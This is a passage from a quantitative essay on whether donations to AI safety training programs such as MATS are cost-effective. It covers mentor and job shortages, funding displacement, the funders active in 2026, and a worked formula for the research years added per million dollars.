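Both can be true if many people are willing to mentor but few are good enough. MATS recruited 12 advisors from safety nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers to rate the would-be mentors on a ten-point scale. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, plus some rated between 5 and 7 who would add variety to the research. MATS chose these cutoffs partly to end up with 80 scholars, so some of those it turned away would presumably have been acceptable in a larger program. Money or staff must therefore have been a limit too. Filling the other 143 requests would have cost about $5 million, not counting extra staff,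 at the $35,000 per place that Kidd quoted for the following summer.

MATS has since found more mentors. It had 100 in summer 2026, more than the number who applied for winter 2024–25. It has also assigned more scholars to each mentor. The median scholar shared a mentor with one other person in summer 2024 and with two others in winter 2024–25. Mentors are therefore a less strict limit on growth than "bottleneck" implies, though assigning each of them even more scholars could lower the quality of supervision.

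After the program, graduates face a shortage of jobs and of the senior people who make jobs possible. The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed in late 2025 were mostly short of experienced researchers, not junior ones. The most specific evidence on unplaced graduates is older and limited. Of the 18 people who answered MATS's follow-up on its 2024 extension, three had no paid work. The supply of graduates has grown a great deal since then, if Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 graduating fellows in 2026 is about right.

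New employers are appearing too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* announced in September 2026 that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aimed to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and grow to between 30 and 100 by September 2027. That is a lot for a new organization, but employing 2,000 fellows would take 20 such institutes even if each reached 100 people. Many fellows are still students or go on to another fellowship, so they don't all need a job at once.

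Money alone doesn't explain the shortage of jobs. Paying one year's 2,500 fellows $80,000 each would cost $200 million a year. Coefficient Giving gave more than $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, so it could pay them all with less than a fifth of its planned 2026 spending. But if 2,500 people joined every year and each stayed for five years, salaries would eventually cost $1 billion a year.

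Several funders say they lack staff. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they have to distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without the hire, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

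At the 20% research discount rate used earlier, making $30 million of grants one year sooner is worth the same as $6 million in extra grants, or about 147 MATS places. That would make a grantmaker a much better investment than a scholar. But the claim appears in an article that encourages people to become grantmakers. The article discloses that its author used to work for Coefficient and wrote it for an organization that Coefficient funds. The calculation also assumes that the new grantmaker finds projects as good as the usual ones.

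There is some reason to doubt that. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before it changed its name, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its giving. But when the foundation looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. A donor also can't simply pay for more grantmakers, because the funders can already afford more staff but struggle to find people they trust with such decisions.

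Money can go unspent while trained people look for work because a foundation can't easily assess hundreds of junior researchers one at a time, and most of them need supervision anyway. The money reaches them through organizations, which experienced people have to found and run. Another junior graduate eases the shortage of such leaders only after several years, when they can lead others, while a graduate who founds a team eases it immediately and creates jobs for other graduates.

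In China, the main limit on AI safety work is money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who would like to work on AI safety full-time but have almost nowhere to do it, apart from a poorly funded PhD track and a handful of jobs. China has hundreds of billionaires, but state control over charities makes it hard to fund independent organizations. A donor who paid for more training there would mainly add people who could work on AI safety only in their spare time.

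### When a gift replaces someone else's

Suppose a donor gives $408,000 so that a program can add ten scholars, but a foundation would otherwise have paid for six of those places. The foundation now keeps its $244,800. Because of this funding displacement, the gift adds only four scholars, at $102,000 each.

The foundation's money has not disappeared, and the full effect of the gift depends on what the foundation does with it.

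| What the foundation does with the $244,800 | Total effect of the gift, in places |
|---|---|
| Never spends it | 4 |
| Spends it at once on something half as good | 7 |
| Spends it a year later on something equally good | 8.8 |
| Spends it at once on something equally good | 10 |

The third row uses the 20% discount rate, which may be the most realistic for a foundation that has more money than staff to give it away. The donor then loses little but has in effect given to the foundation, so the donation's value depends on whether the foundation's other grants are as good as the program. That would disappoint someone who gives to MATS because they disagree with Coefficient's priorities.

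A gift is most likely to displace a large funder's money when that funder already knows and likes the program. About 96% of MATS's gifts in 2025 came from Coefficient and Good Ventures. When Kidd asked other donors to pay for growth in 2026, their gifts could easily have replaced Coefficient's money if Coefficient had not yet decided whether to fund that growth. If it had declined, displacement was unlikely, but the refusal was a reason for caution.

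In defending the value of extra grantmakers, 80,000 Hours argues that philanthropy isn't an efficient market and many good projects go unnoticed, so a grant often pays for something that would not otherwise happen. But it also says that some proposals are still looking for money because other funders had good reasons to pass. Timing matters too. Coefficient once gave early funding to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient, thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, because both had other offers.

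Small donors have an advantage where large ones can't or won't give. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 451* that billionaires have most of the obvious causes covered, but that some partisan organizations and candidates can't accept certain institutional money. AI Safety Camp is a milder case, since Ellen did not list Coefficient among its recent donors, so a gift to the camp probably displaces little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching offer could bring in more money, but it doubles a gift only if the fund would otherwise have kept the matching money or spent it on something worse.

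### Who was paying in 2026

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In late 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of Good Ventures at about $10 billion more. The couple want to give away the vast majority of their wealth as quickly as they can, but it keeps growing. Other billionaires committed more than $200 million to Coefficient's programs that year, but the funds those donors helped start were for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth, so AI safety still depended heavily on Tuna and Moskovitz.

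In September 2026 Coefficient was recruiting founders of new technical safety organizations through Project Tailwind, offering up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization. The project tries to create employers directly, so it competes with training for the same money.

The market for small grants has changed more. The Long-Term Future Fund, the source of Holton and Yagudin's $80,000, closed in 2026 when its managers decided to step back. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that donors had trusted those particular managers, so the organization shut the fund and started a new one with a new team. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview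 Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is closing too.

| Funder | What it pays for | Usual upper limit | MATS places for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | An individual or a new project | $150,000 | 4 |
| Alignment Project | An independent research project | £1 million | about 30 |
| Project Tailwind | Developing an idea for an organization | $2 million | 49 |
| Project Tailwind | Building an organization | $20 million | 490 |

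The last figure is more than the 446 scholars MATS had trained before summer 2026. No one could buy that many places at $40,800 each, because the program would need new offices, staff and mentors.

Two other sources of money are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, according to Shapira (2026) in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Lightcone Commons is a new platform meant to help philanthropists give money away without spending years building their own foundation (Zvi, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

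AI companies pay for much of the training. On its 2026 terms, Anthropic spends about $127,000 per scholar on stipends and computing. At that rate, its roughly 200 scholars since early 2025 would have cost about $25 million. That is more than all the cash gifts MATS reported for 2025, although Anthropic's earlier scholars may have received less and some did not work on safety. If a company would have trained the same person anyway, a donor who pays for a place saves the company money but adds little to the field.

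Much larger sums may come from AI companies' owners and employees. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a $380 billion company valuation. Philanthropy researcher Nan Ransohoff, cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both companies are public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year.

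The pledges are a total, but the other two figures are yearly, so at that valuation the co-founders could cover about one year of Berger's forecast. The forecasts also include giving to all causes. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient planned to spend in 2026.

Rich people don't always give what they promise. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) called the results of the Giving Pledge, which some of the world's wealthiest people signed in 2010, "underwhelming". It blamed the confusing advice and poor infrastructure that new donors face. Those who do give may find few places to send the money. Leicht, in *The Flood*, predicts that employees who want to influence AI policy will have to overfund a handful of advocacy groups or hold off altogether. EA Funds also expects a lot of money and too few organizations to use it, and the new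 fund is meant to help create more.

Anthropic has since gone public, according to Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose most of their value, say 80%, within two years. A commenter on the draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI. If so, such a crash would hit many funders at once, and scholars trained in expectation of the new money might have nobody to pay them. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI progress slowed.

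If the money does arrive, it strengthens the case for training, because each further dollar will buy less and a good researcher will be worth more dollars. Suppose the extra money halves the value of a grantmaker's last dollar. The researcher whom Alexander's respondents valued at $125,000 would then be worth $250,000, and the additionality needed to justify a MATS place would fall from 40% to 20%. In a post that Transformer describes, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the nonprofit SecureBio, argued that a dollar is worth more now if much more money is coming next year. Training also takes time, so if donors wait for the money to arrive before funding it, the new researchers will not be ready until later.

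However, new donors make displacement more likely. MATS is well known, has connections to Anthropic and can spend large sums, so it is an obvious choice for an Anthropic employee with shares to give away. If several other donors would have paid for the next place, a small gift for it is more likely to replace one of theirs.

### Zvi's case against thinking only on the margin

The arguments so far are about what the next dollar adds. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a blogger who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, warns that donors who look only at marginal impact reward the wrong behavior, because organizations respond to how donors choose.

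Suppose two programs each have $3 million, exactly what each needs for its main cohort, and each would like another $500,000 for a less important online course. One program pays for its cohort and asks donors to fund the course. The other pays for the course first and announces that it will have to cancel the cohort unless it raises $500,000. A donor who considers only the effect of the next dollar will give to the second program, because the gift saves a whole cohort. The first program managed its money more responsibly but gets nothing, which gives it a reason to put its own cohort at risk next year.

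Zvi also objects to donors who insist on being the "funder of last resort", giving only when a project would otherwise fail. Each hopes that someone else will pay, so the program can't plan ahead and its staff spend their time raising money. Zvi calls this defecting, as in a game where everyone does better by cooperating, and recommends giving partly to recognize what an organization has already achieved.

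This is a good reason not to punish a program for having reserves or a reliable main funder. It matters most when several donors of similar size support the same program, as at AI Safety Camp, where an edition goes ahead only if enough of them give. It matters less for a small gift to MATS, whose core cohorts don't depend on that gift. A donor who rewards past success also doesn't learn how many researchers the next ten places will add. They can decide to pay a fair share of a program's costs and still want that number before paying for growth.

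In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Zvi gave low priority to talent programs, partly because there was plenty of good direct work to fund and partly because other funders were likely to support training, so a grant might only replace their money. Zvi also suspects that the best opportunities that are easy to recognize "are probably getting funded", and advises donors to use what they know about people and projects that large funders have missed. On that advice, someone who has worked with a promising researcher would do better to fund that person than to pay for a stranger's place at a famous program.

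Zvi gave one counterargument in favor of talent programs: employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have a lot of money to give, which "makes expanding the pool more exciting". Zvi had no time to update the list, according to *Giving Tuesday* (2026), so the earlier version is still the latest full one. The counterargument is stronger now that Anthropic's shares are public. But it applies mainly to people new donors will be short of, such as founders, supervisors and grantmakers. MATS did not open its track for founders until autumn 2026, and most of its places still go to people who will need someone else to create a job for them.

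## A worked estimate for a grant of one million dollars

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to a program like MATS for extra places. The parts of the calculation combine into one formula:

research years added = u × (G ÷ c) × q × (A × D + s × g)

G is the grant and c is the marginal cost of a place, so the grant could fund G ÷ c places. u is the share of the grant that doesn't replace another funder's money, and q is the quality of the added scholars relative to the average scholar.

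The brackets contain the research years gained per scholar. A is additionality, D is the number of discounted years an added researcher stays in the field, s is the share of scholars who would have become researchers anyway but start sooner, and g is the number of years each of them gains.

One research year is a year of work, done now, by an average scholar from the program. Unlike a QARY, it isn't weighted by type of researcher or relevance of topic, so a donor who cares about those has to add the weights.

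### Three cases

Every input in the table is an assumption. The last two rows are results.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the grant not displaced (u) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Marginal cost of a place (c) | $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Relative quality (q) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Additionality (A) | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Discounted career years (D) | 2.44 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Share who start sooner (s) | 20% | 40% | 50% |
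| Years gained by starting sooner (g) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Research years added | 0.25 | 7.2 | 65 |
| Cost per research year | about $4 million | $138,000 | $15,000 |

In the middle case, $1 million buys 20 places, of which 14 are new. The scholars in those 14 places add as much research as 11.2 average scholars. An average scholar adds 0.10 × 4.46 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.646 research years, so the total is 7.2. Half of the scholars add nothing, because they either leave the field or would have started just as soon without the program.

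All three values of u are guesses, because nobody has measured displacement at MATS. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supply nearly all of its gifts, which favors a low value. In favor of a higher value, Kidd wrote in late 2024 that donations through Manifund had let MATS support about 11 additional scholars. This shows that MATS spent the money on places, but not that its main funders would have refused to pay for them.

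The middle cost lies between the $40,800 Kidd quoted for 2026 and $60,000, a safer figure for a new cohort. Under MATS's terms for winter 2027, a technical scholar could cost up to $81,000, and a likely extension would bring that to $100,000 or more. The high case uses $25,000, a figure from a 2024 comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. That figure is out of date, since the winter 2027 stipend alone is $19,200, so the high case describes either MATS as it was in 2024 or a cheaper program.

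For quality, 0.8 is near the middle of the 71–88% range that MATS's selection data suggest. The low value assumes a doubled cohort and very accurate selection. The high value assumes, as yams argued, that different mentors want different people and the next scholar is as good as the rest.

Additionality has the weakest evidence. The low value is near the bottom of the 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points that Heggeness and colleagues found for NIH fellowships, and the middle value is the top of Holton and Yagudin's 5–10% range for AI Safety Camp. Seventy-eight percent of alumni told MATS that their publication might not have happened without the program, and the high value comes from assuming that about a third of them also owe it their careers. None of these values accounts for the possibility that someone equally good would have taken the same job. If that were true for half the added researchers,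 the middle case would fall from 7.2 research years to 4.7.

The career lengths are ten years and three years, both at the 20% research discount rate. The three-year career assumes that AI systems will soon do the work just as well without the scholar. Both assume that the scholar starts work immediately.

Across the whole cohort, scholars start an average of 0.6 months sooner in the low case, 2.4 months in the middle case and six months in the high case. Using the figure of about 1.4 months implied by MATS's 2024 alumni survey would reduce the middle result to 6.3 research years. The middle case uses a higher figure because publication dates don't reflect any time that scholars save in finding a job.

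### Which inputs matter

The high case produces about 260 times as many research years as the low case. The cost per scholar accounts for a factor of 4, displacement for 2.5, quality for 2, and the research years gained per scholar for 13. A donor who knew the exact cost per scholar would still face a 65-fold range.

The next table starts from the middle case and changes one input at a time to its low or high value.

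| Input changed | Research years at the low value | Research years at the high value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | 3.6 ($276,000 each) | 14.5 ($69,000) | 4.0 |
| Additionality | 3.7 ($267,000) | 14.7 ($68,000) | 3.9 |
| Share not displaced | 4.1 ($242,000) | 10.3 ($97,000) | 2.5 |
| Relative quality | 4.5 ($221,000) | 9.0 ($111,000) | 2.0 |
| Years gained by starting sooner | 6.1 ($164,000) | 9.5 ($106,000) | 1.5 |
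| Discounted career years | 5.0 ($201,000) | 7.2 ($138,000) | 1.5 |
| Share who start sooner | 6.1 ($164,000) | 7.8 ($128,000) | 1.3 |

Cost and additionality affect the estimate about equally, although additionality varies by a factor of eight and cost by a factor of only four. This is because earlier starts contribute 2.2 research years however few researchers the program adds, so low additionality reduces the total less than it otherwise would. If a donor gave no credit for earlier starts, additionality would matter twice as much as cost.

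A donor can also learn more about cost more easily than about additionality. MATS could estimate the cost of 20 more places in an afternoon by comparing its budget with and without them. A good estimate of additionality would take a study of past applicants or several years of admissions lotteries.

The full range of 0.25 to 65 research years overstates the uncertainty, because all seven inputs are unlikely to be at their worst or best at once. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the result has roughly a 90% chance of being between 2 and 22 research years, or $45,000 to $500,000 per research year.

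The errors are probably not independent. An established funder is most likely to have paid anyway for the cheap places in an existing cohort, so a cost of $25,000 will rarely occur together with zero displacement, which narrows the range. A shortage of good mentors would widen it, since it could lower both the quality of the added scholars' work and their chance of a research career.

### Adding the salaries

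The $138,000 in the middle case pays only for training, and somebody must then employ the researchers. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI offers $120,000 to $190,000 a year, plus travel and equipment, in its job advertisement *Research Scientist*.

Employing someone costs more than their salary. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and the equivalent of 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 each. Its expansion budget adds about three people for another $1 million, so each added person would cost at least as much. These figures count all staff, so the cost per researcher would be higher.

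At $150,000 a year, a new researcher who is 80% as good as the average scholar costs $187,500 in salary per research year. Training costs raise the total to about $326,000. This calculation discounts later salaries at the same rate as later research, because the money a donor spends on a salary in 2030 could have bought other research in 2030 rather than today.

An existing researcher who earns the same salary and is as good as an average scholar would provide a year of research for $150,000. If philanthropy pays for everything, funding that researcher directly costs less than half as much as training a new one. If a company or government pays the new researcher's salary, training is slightly cheaper, at $138,000.

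Evidence on who pays is poor. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 46% of 106 respondents reported receiving funding after the program, but the results don't include the amounts or the funders. The survey also found 50–100% of respondents in each cohort at a frontier lab and 83–100% at an AI safety organization. These categories must overlap, so the results can't be used to determine how many alumni work for donor-funded employers.

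### The additionality at which training breaks even

The comparison also depends on how much safety research the existing researcher would have done without funding. Let e be the share of the funded year that would not otherwise have gone to safety research. If the salary is W, direct funding costs W ÷ e per added research year.

If donors pay a share f of new researchers' later salaries, training costs

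c ÷ [u × q × (A × D + s × g)] + f × W ÷ q

per research year. Setting the two costs equal and solving for additionality gives the break-even value:

A = [c ÷ (u × W × (q ÷ e − f)) − s × g] ÷ D

With the middle inputs, W = $150,000, e = 1 and f = 0, the first term in the outer brackets is $50,000 ÷ ($105,000 × 0.8) = 0.595. Subtracting 0.2 for earlier starts and dividing by 4.46 gives 8.9%. Training is then the better purchase if more than 8.9% of the added scholars become researchers only because of it.

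| Share of later salaries that donors pay | Existing researcher would have done no safety research unfunded | A quarter as much | Half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Half | 31% | 14% | 5.2% |
| All | impossible | impossible | 13% |

The middle assumption of 10% is high enough for training to be cheaper than direct funding in four of the nine cells. In the two cells marked "impossible", direct funding would be cheaper even if every scholar were an added researcher. Moving across a row can change the result as much as any plausible dispute about MATS's own additionality, so an estimate for training alone isn't enough to compare the two.

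*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* avoids the problem by assuming in its baselines that the scientist or PhD student would have done nothing relevant to safety without the money. This is the first column and the best case for direct funding. The assumption may be right for a machine learning professor who changes topic because of a grant, but it is much less likely to be right for an alumnus of a safety fellowship who is applying to several funders at once. Grantmakers could estimate e by checking what the applicants they narrowly rejected did the following year. Training programs could make the same comparison.

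The break-even additionality also depends on the existing researcher's cost and ability. If donors pay none of the later salaries and the existing researcher would have done no safety research without funding, it is 21% for someone who costs $80,000, Holton and Yagudin's figure for independent researchers. At Forethought's figure of $317,000, it is 1.8%. But experienced staff should also achieve more. If an existing researcher who costs $150,000 does twice as much as an average scholar, the break-even value rises from 8.9% to 22%.

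In the other two cases, the choice between funding training and paying an existing researcher a salary of $150,000 doesn't depend on additionality, if donors pay none of the later salaries and the existing researcher would otherwise have done no safety research. With the low inputs, the salary provides more research per dollar even if additionality is 100%. With the high inputs, training provides more even if additionality is zero, because earlier starts alone provide research at $50,000 a year.

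MATS has itself sought money for a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, as part of Kidd's appeal for 2026. A donor should assess the residency more like direct funding than like another 20 places.

### What the formula leaves out

**Research during the program.** Each scholar works 480 hours in a 12-week cohort, or 0.24 of a research year. In the middle case, the total is 2.7 research years if scholars work at full productivity and would otherwise have done no research. If they are half as productive and 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, the total is about 0.8. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its first 446 scholars, or about one for every three scholars, but some of those papers may date from after the program. A donor who includes this research must count the time gained from careers starting earlier only from the end of the program, to avoid counting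 the same weeks twice.

**Mentors' time.** At 12 to 36 hours per scholar, the 14 new places take up to a quarter of a research year from mentors. If a mentor's hour is worth ten of an average scholar's, the loss could reach 2.5 research years, a third of the middle estimate. Mentors could also gain as much as they lose. Manifund's page for MATS lists benefits such as help with research, new critiques of alignment proposals, and time saved by the program's operations. No one has published a count of the hours mentors lose and save, so it is uncertain whether the net effect is a gain or a loss.

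**Organizations founded by alumni.** Kidd reports that 10% of alumni from before 2025 founded AI safety organizations or teams. In the middle case, that is about one founder per grant. If one founder in ten needed the program, and each resulting organization added ten researchers for three years, the grant would add another 2.7 research years. The one-in-ten share is invented, and the estimate overcounts organizations that alumni founded together. Donors may also have to pay the ten researchers. Still, a small chance of producing another organization like Apollo could be worth more than several ordinary careers.

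Smaller effects of this kind are harder to count. One alumnus told MATS they had organized two conferences that probably would not have happened otherwise. Another had drawn more people at their university into alignment research, and their adviser was about to teach a course on safety.

**Harm.** MATS first reported that five alumni from its first four programs were working on AI capabilities, then corrected this to three. That is 4% of the 74 respondents, including those who replied late. If all three went into capabilities work because of MATS, and each cancels the work of one safety researcher, the middle case falls from 7.2 research years to 5.2. If each cancels the work of about 3.6 safety researchers, the grant has no net benefit. The 4% could be too low if alumni who went into capabilities work were less willing to answer a survey about their contribution to safety.

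The program can also discourage people. Many alumni who answered MATS's question about negative effects reported none, but one said that the program had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. Another, whom the formula would count as a success, would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.
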